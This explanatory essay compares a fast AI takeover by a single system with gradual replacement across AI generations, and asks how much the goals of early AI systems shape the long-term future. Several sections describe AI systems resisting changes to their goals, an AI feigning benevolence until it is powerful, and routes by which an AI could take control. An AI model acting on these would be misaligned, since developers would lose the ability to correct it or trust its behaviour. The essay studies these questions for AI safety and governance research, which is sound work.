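# Fast AI takeover or gradual replacement by AI generations: how much early AI goals shape the long-term future

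## The two transitions and what leverage means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can do. People who expect AGI commonly imagine two ways that control over the world might pass from people to machines. In one, a single AI system takes control soon after it is created. In the other, developers repeatedly replace their AI systems with newly trained ones, and each generation does more of the economy's work, until AI systems make most of the important decisions. The difference matters for whether shaping the goals of the first advanced systems affects the long-term future, and whether anyone can predict the effect.

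Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) is a report on why advanced AI might endanger humanity. In the published comments on it, Ngo wrote that the case for safety work requires both that changing the goals of the first AGIs is feasible and that doing so has a long-term influence. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that a great deal depends on how the transition goes. He thought altering the first AI's goals would be "super influential" in a fast transition to a "singleton", a world with one decision-maker at the top. If many generations of AI gradually become most of the economy and then control everything, he thought it would be much harder to alter the outcome predictably.

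Either of Ngo's two claims can be true without the other. A company can change a chatbot's manner in a week and lose the change at the next model release. It is also possible for a goal to be very hard to instil and for nobody to be able to remove it later. MacAskill's word "predictably" adds a further condition, since an early choice might change everything that follows without anyone being able to predict whether the change will be for better or worse.

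### Singletons, path-dependence and lock-in

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A machine dictator could fit this definition, but so could a democratic world republic, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and enforce it. A singleton may contain many different people and machines with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thought a singleton could arise suddenly, through a technological breakthrough that gives one agency a decisive lead, or gradually, as support builds for a body able to stop arms races. MacAskill's comment concerned only singletons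 that an AI system brings about fast.

A lead of that size is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) cites Bostrom's later definition, an advantage "sufficient to enable complete world domination", and narrows it to having an effective countermeasure against every move the opponents could make. Having this advantage does not by itself create a singleton, because the holder might choose not to use it. The same paper contrasts the singleton with a "multipolar" scenario, in which AI systems stop improving before any of them has such an advantage, perhaps because states have signed a treaty. A singleton could still form later in that scenario.

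Gradual replacement is a transition in which many successive AI systems come to do most economic work and then make most decisions, with no halt in progress. An AI generation is a set of systems that newly trained systems replace, as one model release replaces another. "Early goals" are the aims and dispositions of the first systems able to do most of what people can do.

Early goals matter in either transition to the extent that the outcome is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example. Manufacturers might have settled on another layout, but once typists had learned QWERTY, there was little reason to switch. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) gives an example from AI, where the choice between publishing a model's weights for anyone to download and keeping the model behind a paid interface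 already affects who adopts the technology and who governs it.

Most path-dependence fades. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill answers the objection that the effects of what people do now will "wash out" over a long enough time. He sets three conditions that an effect must meet to escape this objection: it could easily have failed to occur, it lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes the expected value of the future. A keyboard layout meets the first condition but almost certainly fails the other two.

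Lock-in is the strong form of leverage. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if an informed observer would have been notably uncertain before then about how it would turn out in the long run, but would consider far fewer outcomes likely afterwards. This differs from the term's usual meaning in the history of technology, which is that a choice has become difficult to reverse. The paper's examples include human extinction and a scenario in which independent groups send colonising missions into space in different directions, making worldwide coordination permanently impossible.

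Under this definition, society can keep changing after lock-in. In MacAskill's example, either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence arrives. The system of government might change beyond recognition under either, but which country won could still make a large difference to how things turn out. He also points out that there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century.

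A singleton and a lock-in are therefore separate events. A world dictator could later give up power or reconsider how to use it, so a singleton need not lead to a lock-in. The colonising missions produce a lock-in that rules out a singleton. Anyone who holds that a fast singleton makes early goals decisive needs to explain why its goals would stay fixed. One possible reason is that exact copies of the original system keep checking its successors.

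### Three variables in one contrast

MacAskill's two cases differ in at least three ways. The first is speed, the calendar time between the first AGIs and a world in which AI systems make most decisions. The second is concentration, or how many independent agents hold power at the end. The third is the number of AI generations before control settles. A fast transition need not be concentrated or involve few generations. Starting with a fast singleton and changing one variable at a time gives worlds that are unfamiliar but coherent.

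| Speed | Concentration | AI generations | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | One agency | Few | One system improves itself, overtakes every rival and takes control within months |
| Fast | One agency | Many | A leading developer's systems design their own successors dozens of times in a year, and only the last of these takes control |
| Fast | Many agencies | Few | Several developers reach AGI together, none of them far ahead, and people hand over most decisions within two years |
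| Slow | One agency | Few | Over decades, states join a treaty that one unaltered AI system enforces |
| Slow | Many agencies | Many | Gradual replacement |

The existing vocabulary tends to hide this. Writers on the subject call the arrival of powerful AI a "takeoff" and argue over whether it will be fast or slow. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists the definitions in use, because people who argued for one speed or the other often turned out to mean something quite different when they had to spell it out. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* separates some of the claims involved. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario, there is an intelligence explosion (AI systems improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next), one project jumps suddenly ahead of the whole world, and that project wins. Paul Christiano's scenario has an intelligence explosion but no sudden jump and no single winner.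 Daniel Kokotajlo's shows that a single winner does not require a sudden jump, since large changes come to the world beforehand and no project jumps suddenly ahead, but one still ends up with a decisive strategic advantage.

That comparison has no column for AI generations, but their number may matter more than calendar time to whether early goals last. Each time new systems replace old ones, goals may fail to carry over. If AI systems did the research, a great many replacements could happen in a single year, and the system that finally took control would be many generations removed from the one whose goals people had worked on. That transition would be fast and end in a singleton, but MacAskill's reason for doubting the influence of early goals would still apply. Calendar time also matters because it gives people a chance to notice mistakes and competitors a chance to catch up.

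### Leverage

Leverage is the expected long-run effect of a given effort to shape early goals. It is the product of four factors:

**leverage = c × s × p × V**

Suppose a parent wants a new school to teach music every day, and spends an evening trying to persuade its first head teacher.

The factor *c* is how much the effort changes the probability that the first systems get the intended goals. For the parent, it is how much that evening raises the chance of daily music. If the head had already decided in favour, or if nobody could have persuaded her, *c* is zero, however good the idea. Someone who is highly confident that the first AGIs will have good goals anyway therefore has reason to expect little from further effort. With AI, *c* also has a technical side, because a developer may intend one goal and train a system that has another.

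The variable *s* is the share of the world's decisions that those first systems control. In the example, it is the fraction of the town's children who attend the school, which may be the town's only school or one of thirty. *s* weights decisions by importance rather than counting users, so a system that directs an army or drafts laws has a larger share than one that writes a million advertisements.

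The fraction of the effect that lasts is *p*, and both value drift and selection can reduce it. Value drift is a change in goals that no competitive pressure drives. For example, the first head retires, and her successor, who likes music but never heard the reasons for the policy, lets it slip to three days a week. Selection is the spread of some goals at the expense of others because their holders gain more resources, users or copies. This happens if parents start choosing schools by examination results, the musical school loses pupils to its rivals, and the practice dwindles across the town. The retention rate is the fraction of a deliberate change that survives one handover, and small losses compound over many handovers. But an effect can also outlast the goals behind it. If the first head built a concert hall, later heads may go on using it whatever they think of music. Similarly, an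 early AI system could leave a lasting mark through a treaty or an institution even if no later system shared its goals.

*p* includes only the foreseeable part of an effect. The colour of the school's front door may change who stops to talk to whom and, through a chain of accidents, the history of the town. But nobody choosing the paint could predict the direction of those changes, so they cancel out in expectation.

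Finally, *V* is the difference in value that the intended goals would make if they directed everything and lasted. For the parent, it is how much better a childhood with daily music is than one without. For AI, it is the difference in value between a future governed entirely by the intended goals and one governed by the goals the systems would otherwise have had. If the two sets of goals are almost equally good, *V* is small.

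Because the factors multiply, the product is close to zero if any one of them is. Finnveden and colleagues list several views of the far future on which this would happen. If Darwinian pressure drives all intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or if moral reflection reliably leads every civilisation to the same higher goal, the starting point doesn't matter and *p* is almost zero. If the choices of intelligent beings stay unpredictable for ever, early events may have large effects, but nobody could foresee them. Finnveden and colleagues' own view, that civilisation could become stable in many different forms depending on what happens early, does allow high leverage.

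*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives a closely related formula, which splits the value that an event adds through some feature of the world into three factors. Significance is the feature's average value per unit of time over the extra time the event brings about, persistence is how long the feature lasts given the event, and contingency is the share of that duration due to the event. In the paper's worked example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It would be present in only the middle two periods without the event, but is present in all four with it. Persistence is then 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. Their product is 9, the total value of the two added periods.

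Roughly, *V* corresponds to significance, *p* to persistence (expressed as a fraction rather than a length of time) and *c* to contingency, while *s* has no counterpart. MacAskill and colleagues use "leverage" more narrowly, to mean how much easier progress on a problem is at the present margin than on average over the whole problem. The broader sense is closer to MacAskill's test for influence in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Under that test, one time is more influential than another if someone concerned for the long-term future would rather give an extra unit of resources, for direct work, to a like-minded person living in the first than to one living in the second.

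They also warn that the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. An umbrella seller who sells 40 umbrellas at £10 on wet days and 10 at £6 on dry days takes £230 a day on average if half the days are wet. Multiplying the average number sold, 25, by the average price, £8, gives only £200, because price and sales rise together. The same is likely to hold for *s* and *p*. A system that controls nearly everything has few rivals to wear its goals away, so averaging each factor over all possible futures and then multiplying would understate leverage. It is safer to multiply the factors within each scenario and then average the results.

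In a fast singleton, on the usual view, *s* is close to the whole and *p* is high. Bostrom thought that a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He also observed that a bad singleton, unlike a badly run state in a divided world, has no neighbours that it might lose ground to or learn from. There is also some reason to expect a larger *V*, since a singleton with good goals could avoid arms races and other waste that competitors with equally good goals might be unable to stop.

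Gradual replacement is supposed to lower *s*, because many developers share the market, and to lower *p* further, because there are more handovers and more competition. The share may not be small if most developers copy the same training methods. A slower transition may also raise *c*, because developers can see early systems go wrong while the damage is still limited, and try again. The makers of a fast singleton might have little warning and only one attempt. MacAskill's 2020 comparison was in effect about *s* and *p*. A reply in the same discussion disputed that the fast case is easier to steer, and its argument was largely about *c*.

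## The case that a fast singleton makes the first system's goals decisive

The claim that *s* and *p* would be highest in a fast singleton comes mainly from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They reasoned that an AI system able to improve itself could overtake everyone else and use its lead to end serious competition. From then on, its goals would determine every important decision. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls this the original Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm and reports the common objection that it is very unrealistic.

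### From self-improvement to control

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, start from the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Each improvement speeds up progress by making the AI better at AI research, but progress also gets harder because the easiest improvements come first. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected progress to be fast anyway, partly because there might be enough spare computers to run many copies of the new software at high speed. They also saw no reason to think human intelligence is near a limit, since we may be the dumbest species capable of building a technological civilisation.

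Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the same conflict as a ratio:

**rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. If people supply a fixed amount of effort and recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves by the same amount every month. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, which Bostrom calls the crossover, effort grows along with intelligence and improvement becomes exponential. But if recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence does, the system again improves by the same amount every month. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall and thought a fast or medium takeoff likely, without excluding a slow one. The guide calls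 this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and disagrees with it.

Fast improvement turns a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. Suppose two projects are six months apart. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Bostrom thought the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a fast takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on Katja Grace's reading group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He accepted that very rapid changes in capability would give someone such an advantage, especially if the changes surprised the rest of the world. Without rapid changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he thought a very successful AI company was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize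 everyone else's.

A system could also be far more capable than its rivals and still trade with them, as strong countries usually do with weak ones. *Paths to singleton*, a framework for comparing takeoff scenarios, explains that people mostly trade because conquest takes a lot of resources and enslaving people destroys much of the value of their work. But an AI with a large enough lead could conquer its rivals with few resources, and it could run copies of itself on captured computers, using them as well as their former owners did. It could then use its superior technology to stop anyone else from catching up, as Bostrom suggested. *Paths to singleton* concludes that if a singleton is coming, the values of the AI that makes the decisions might be the only problem worth solving. If power stays divided, institutions that give agents a reason to cooperate may matter more.

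But a singleton's goals may come from more than one AI. The same framework describes a negotiated surrender, in which a weaker AI that holds 30% of the two sides' combined resources gives up without a fight. In return, the stronger AI changes its own goals so that it will spend up to 30% of those resources on what the weaker one wanted. A singleton formed through several such deals would pursue a mixture of goals, and the first system's goals might be only part of it.

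A singleton could also leave some decisions to others. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background conditions, such as basic security, and was otherwise almost undetectable in people's daily lives. People or their elected representatives could decide what else it did. The first system's goals would then determine those background conditions but leave most other questions open.

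Yudkowsky and his co-authors compare the first self-improving AI to the first strand of RNA that could copy itself, which was crude but mattered historically because it came first. The comparison better supports the claim that coming first matters than the claim that goals persist. The strand's descendants competed and changed for billions of years, and someone who saw the original could hardly have predicted an oak tree. A singleton could prevent that kind of competition, but its goals might still change from within.

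### Why a system would protect its goals

The usual reason for expecting an AI to keep its goals comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His 2008 talk (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009) used the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. Suppose someone proposes to rewrite it so that it also likes checkers. It judges every choice by how much chess will result, and it would play less chess if it liked checkers, so the robot resists the change. Yudkowsky and his co-authors make the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't want to kill people now.

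Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An intelligent system will still change its plans for reaching those goals when it learns something new. Bostrom thought that for software, keeping its goals could matter more than survival, because a program that shuts down while an exact copy runs elsewhere has lost very little by its own standards.

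Omohundro also expected advanced systems to make their goals clear and consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, spending money on petrol and never ending up better off. Other agents can exploit such inconsistencies, so a system has reason to remove them. Bostrom doubted how general this pressure is. He pointed out that an agent who never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs. A singleton has no outside bookmakers, so an AI might take control with muddled goals and have little reason to fix them. Omohundro would answer that a self-improving system looks for weaknesses that nobody is exploiting yet, and removes them if doing so takes few resources.

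Both men listed exceptions in which an agent would choose to change its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises to gain others' trust, or a taste for revenge to deter attacks. It might delete part of a complicated goal if that part takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. Or it might want to have different goals, as a selfish person can want to become compassionate. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later piece on Omohundro's website, adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might accept altered goals to avoid destruction.

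Most of these exceptions require other agents with something to offer or threaten. A singleton with no such agents to deal with has more reason to keep its goals than a competitor would. But it may have had to change its goals in bargains with such agents while gaining power. The goals it holds when it takes control could then differ from those its developers gave it.

A system may also have a reason to keep its goals and still fail to keep them. Omohundro warned that a system modifying itself could accidentally make a subtle change to its goals, and would act on the wrong goals from then on. Its original goals might be buried in complicated code that it did not fully understand. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper on which he based the talk, defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. A drive to preserve goals therefore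 does not guarantee that a system will succeed.

Yudkowsky and his co-authors attach a similar condition to the Gandhi example. Most goals should be stable if the AI can correctly predict the results of modifying itself, which may involve a million successive changes to its code. They proposed research on how to build AI whose benevolent motives would survive this process, which is needed because an AI could want to keep a goal and still lose it.

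A system unsure whether a more capable successor would share its goals could simply stop improving. In a close race, that might let a rival overtake it. A singleton would have no rival close enough to do so, so it could stop, or test each change for as long as it liked.

### How a dominant institution could hold its goals

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could pursue almost any goals its founders chose for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that such an institution already exists, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. They also assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and that people have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals.

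Aligned AI at about the human level would be enough for the founders, so they would not need to solve alignment in its hardest form. The institution could ban unaligned systems, so its own would not have to keep up with them, and it could spend as long as it liked inspecting each of its systems. These systems also would not have to match the founders' values perfectly. For example, a system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction can get some borderline cases wrong and still stop every serious violation.

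The founders would first have to record what they wanted. Written instructions are a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. An institution could instead store an AI system that had discussed a great many cases with the founders and understood the purpose behind their rules. It could protect the stored data from accidental errors by keeping several copies and restoring any damaged copy to match the majority. If each copy of a number independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. Keeping the copies in many different places would prevent an earthquake or other local disaster from damaging them all at once.

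Even with error correction, an AI's goals might shift as it learns, just as a judge with a perfect memory may still change her views after reading the newspapers. An AI that acts in the world has to learn about it, and its goals are more likely to shift if they consist of many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to.

The main proposed remedy is to consult the original AI. Suppose the founders wanted to preserve democracy, and a century later the institution must decide whether digital minds should vote. It could start up the stored AI exactly as it was at the founding and explain only what the AI needed to know to judge the question. To reduce the influence of any one explanation, it could start several copies, present the arguments to each in a different order, and let them discuss the answer. If some copies had drifted at random, a majority vote would overrule them.

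A vote does not help if a persuasive but bad argument misleads every copy in the same way, so Finnveden and his co-authors also propose having systems that know less supervise those that know more. For example, an AI engineer might spend years on a new design but need approval for each idea from copies that had spent much less time on it. The institution could also regularly test its systems in simulated crises, reset them to an earlier state, and refuse to consider arguments that kept causing trouble. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether, although doing so too early might leave it stuck on Earth when the planet became uninhabitable.

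The institution would also have to suppress rivals. If its loyal AI systems far outnumbered people, it could assign one to watch each person. When the paper came out, eight powerful AI chips cost about $10 an hour to rent and together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. There were too few of those chips to watch everyone, but manufacturers could make more. Finnveden and his co-authors doubted that so much surveillance would be necessary, since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle parts of space beyond its control. An institution that kept old AI for the sake of stability might also have to ban better AI, because its own systems might not understand what a much more capable system was doing.

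Past regimes that were meant to last for ever have fallen. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. One reply is that regimes have usually fallen because of foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technologies that favour different values, or desertion by soldiers or officials, and that a worldwide institution run by loyal AI systems that do not age would avoid all of these. That is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the historical record, but nobody has ever run such an institution, so it might also fail in new ways.

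Finnveden and his co-authors are more confident about preserving information and defending a dominant institution than about keeping AI systems loyal to its goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. The economist Robin Hanson is among those who doubt that values could stay fixed for so long. Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could simply stagnate. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

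They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely, and they accept that almost nobody may want to build one whose goals its founders could never change. But nobody would have to plan for a million years at the outset. Leaders who wanted security for the next few decades might build in enough stability to provide it, then find that extending it to centuries took few extra resources.

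This paper leaves two gaps in the case that the first system's goals would be decisive. The first is that the goals that last might not be that system's. The institution preserves the goals it has when it becomes stable, and its founders might choose those goals long after the first AGI, perhaps after centuries of debate.

The paper also does not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, the situation that worried Yudkowsky. An AI that seized power would have dominance, but it might not know how to build successors that shared its goals. Unlike human founders, it could copy itself exactly. This would solve the problem for some goals, such as increasing the number of paperclips in the world, because all the copies would be working toward the same outcome. But if the system's goal were power for itself, each copy would seek power for itself and become a rival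 to the original.

### Whether decisive goals give anyone leverage

The first system's goals could determine the whole future even if people had little influence over those goals. Similarly, a coin toss may decide which team bats first in a cricket match, but neither captain gains anything by thinking hard about whether to call heads. In the earlier formula, *s* and *p* would be close to one and *c* would be close to zero.

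Bostrom and Yudkowsky both thought *c* might be small. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He added that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice, and that one devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cared about human welfare. Yudkowsky and his co-authors thought human values were extremely complicated in ways people could not see by introspection. They also warned that an AI with dangerous goals might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, so its developers could not tell from its behaviour whether they had given it the goals they intended.

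Goal preservation makes this harder, because a system that defends its goals against later corruption will also defend mistaken goals against its developers' corrections. If *p* is high for this reason, most of the opportunity to affect *c* comes before the system can resist. Even a small effect at that stage could be worth a great deal. If *s* and *p* are both near one, raising the chance of good goals by one in a thousand is worth almost a thousandth of *V*. But the argument that a singleton's goals would last gives no reason to believe that anyone can achieve even that increase.

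A singleton might also revise its values. Yudkowsky and his co-authors hoped that it would, because an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But they thought random changes would usually be worse than no change. They suggested giving an AI the goal of doing what people would tell it to do if they knew as much as it did and could consider many more moral arguments. Such a system could keep that goal forever while its idea of what people would want changed completely.

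How much the starting values matter then depends on whether reflection would lead institutions with very different values to the same conclusions. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that it might if they were all willing to pursue philosophy far enough, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. But an institution that refused to investigate such questions could keep its original values, so the choice of whether to reflect might matter a great deal.

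Reflection might also lead to different conclusions for reasons nobody could foresee. If a system's conclusions depended on which arguments it encountered first, its developers could affect the result without knowing in which direction. That influence would not count toward *p*, which includes only foreseeable effects.

Intelligence alone does not ensure that different starting goals converge. Bostrom pointed out that even if moral truths would motivate any fully rational being, a system could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand them. Many humane outlooks might therefore converge, while a machine that wanted only to count grains of sand kept that goal. Developers would then gain little by choosing carefully between two humane outlooks and a great deal by making sure that the system had either of them.

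## The case that early goals wash out over many AI generations

A singleton could keep its goals because it would have no serious rivals. In gradual replacement, rival developers keep releasing better systems, and earlier goals can be lost each time a new generation takes over. People who expect gradual replacement often compare it with earlier technological revolutions, which changed the world enormously even though hardly anyone seems to have steered them.

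### How farming spread

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thought AI might change the world as much as industrialisation had, but he did not think this was enough to show that anyone could influence the result. Somebody in 1750 who knew industrialisation was coming would have had little idea how to make the year 2000 better. They might have tried to help a particular country industrialise first. England did industrialise first and became extremely powerful, but 200 years later its position had faded.

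Someone in 10,000 BC who foresaw farming would have been even more helpless. Garfinkel's explanation was that the world of the Neolithic Revolution, when people first took up farming, was "anarchic" in the sense used in international relations. Its many communities had conflicting interests and little ability to coerce one another or make credible promises.

Suppose five bands share a plain and all prefer hunting to farming. If one band starts growing grain, it can feed more people on the same land, and eventually it outnumbers each of its neighbours. The others must then farm too or lose their land. All five might be happier if they agreed never to farm and kept to it, but no band can trust the others to do so, and none is strong enough to enforce the agreement. Garfinkel concluded that the spread of farming was close to inevitable, even though there is some evidence that people often preferred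 to hunt and gather. Farming seems to have brought more slavery, more disease and lower living standards, and it spread so slowly that the people living through the change probably did not notice it.

A band that went on hunting could decide how to live, so *c* in the leverage formula was high. But the decision lasted only until a farming neighbour wanted the land, so *p* was close to zero.

*Why do we need social singularity?* favours an image from Roland's book *War and Technology* (2016), in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The image suits a community that can make one decision for everybody, but on Garfinkel's plain there are five bands, and if one adopts the technology, the others have to follow.

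More recent history provides some evidence that rivalry has this effect. *Technological change and the international system* finds that, over the past two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. The proposed explanation is that leaders feared attack or coercion by other countries. But this evidence is about technologies, and countries with very different religions and laws can all build railways. Competition could likewise force every developer to build fast, capable AI systems without determining many of those systems' goals.

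Garfinkel also thought norms and institutions tend to change even without strong competition, and that this was especially true before writing existed. A few religious and philosophical traditions have lasted a couple of thousand years in altered forms, but he thought any particular tradition was unlikely to survive that long. He said states seem to have "some sort of half-life". Ancient Egypt was a dominant power for thousands of years, but its culture now has little influence.

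Some early choices have lasted better. The United States still has the separation of powers its founders intended, although the presidency is probably far stronger than they wanted, and Garfinkel imagined that much else would horrify them. He thought Confucius would find some aspects of modern China closer to his hopes than if Confucianism had never caught on, even though people now interpret it very differently. But Confucianism was one of several philosophies competing in ancient China, and someone who devoted their life to one of the others might have left almost nothing behind.

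Garfinkel has agreed that the faster the AI transition is, the weaker the comparison with farming becomes. If the first AGI were more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its properties would have a huge effect on the future. He gave two reasons why AI could differ from farming. First, sudden, centralised progress might make one political community much more powerful than all the others, so that the world was no longer anarchic. Second, values and institutions might be more stable once AI systems ran most things, particularly if little rivalry remained. A group with disproportionate influence over those systems might then keep it for a very long time.

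That greater stability would benefit whoever had influence when people stepped back from most decisions. This might happen many generations after the first AGI. In the interview, Garfinkel was much less sure that anything people do today would still matter by then if the process was slow.

### Why immortality does not fix values

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that AI could let someone preserve their values indefinitely, because AI systems do not age and can copy themselves onto new machines. Hanson disagreed in his review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022).

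Hanson complained that MacAskill had mixed up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent anyone from departing from its values. Or nobody might take over, but competition in a stable environment could eventually make the fittest values the most common. The first AI systems' goals would matter much less in the second case, because the environment would determine which values were fittest.

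Immortality does not by itself lead to a takeover. Hanson pointed out that, until recently, people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Immortality does not keep values stable either. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but people keep altering what it does, and a program that nobody maintains eventually stops working as the systems around it change. Hanson saw many good reasons to doubt that an AGI would, as some people imagine, store its values in a separate module unaffected by whatever else it learned.

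A reader of the review objected that firms do age. Founders leave, successful companies become arrogant and bureaucratic, and whatever made them special gets diluted. If a firm's values change because it ages, a system that did not age might avoid that change. But the reader also thought that most of the natural laws that make complex systems age apply to firms, and they might also apply to large organisations of AI systems.

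Hanson's examples don't rule out that an immortal institution could keep its values if it also had other advantages. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's proposed institution has several, including exact copies of its original AI, constant checks on newer systems and enough power to suppress rivals. A developer in a competitive market could make the copies but not suppress its rivals. It might keep the first AGI unaltered for a thousand years and consult it daily. But if all its customers had moved to other companies' newer systems, the old AGI's goals would have survived without influencing any important decisions.

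Hanson thought that only Bostrom's fast-takeover scenario came close to showing how one set of values could be imposed everywhere, and he was sceptical of it. MacAskill claimed that slower transitions could have the same result, but Hanson found no explanation in the book of how. He added that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

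Hanson also worried about attempts to protect good values from competition. MacAskill favoured a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity stays safe and debates what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Hanson thought an authority strong enough to restrain competition for that long might impose its own values instead. He guessed that values would converge much faster under such an authority than under competition. Early goals might then last, but they might not be good.

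### When institutions no longer need people

A goal can also lose its intended effect without changing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its users asked.

The argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without people. Workers receive about 60% of US income, a share that has changed little for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Firms pay workers because they need their labour, and they try to make things workers want because workers have money to spend. If AI systems did the work more cheaply,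 most of that money would stop going to workers.

Governments also depend on taxpayers for money, and on officials, soldiers and police officers, who might refuse to carry out an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives off taxes on AI companies to a rentier state, which gets much of its income from a source such as oil and so has less need of its citizens' cooperation. An AI-powered state might not even need human soldiers, as an oil state does. Garfinkel (2021) argued in *Is democracy a fad?* that elites have less reason to accept democracy if automation makes labour less valuable, and he thought a return to dictatorship as the usual form of government was more likely than not.

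According to the argument about culture, ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what there is to read could keep such a belief going after it had harmed the people who once held it.

Competition is again why people might let this happen. A company that requires a person to approve every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps human officers in charge of its defences may fall behind its rivals. Attempts to fix one institution can also weaken another. For example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone a generous income. People could still afford what they needed, but the government they relied on for income would no longer depend on them.

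Kulveit and colleagues point out that each AI system could go on following its instructions correctly while all this happened. Suppose a supermarket chain's AI manager aims to earn as much as possible for the owners. While most of the customers are people, it does this by selling food. If most of the spending later comes from companies run by AI systems, the same goal might lead it to turn the shops into data centres, which would affect people very differently. In the leverage formula, *p* can therefore fall even when every new system inherits the original goal.

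*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes how small-scale disempowerment could contribute to this. A team of people and AI systems might produce work that expresses different values than the people would have expressed alone. If such teams are more efficient, they may still replace other teams, and more of the work that shapes the economy and culture would then depart from human values.

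### Replies to Gradual Disempowerment

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. Wages might disappear, but people would still own the companies, machines and land, and could have AI systems invest the income for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could quickly make more of them, and the competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. On this view, a small number of people would probably end up owning almost everything. The author guessed that, if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, the disempowerment of all humans would be about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

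But owning most of an economy does not guarantee owning most of the economy that replaces it. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. A family that puts all its money into a fund of today's largest companies might likewise own very little of the industries that matter in fifty years.

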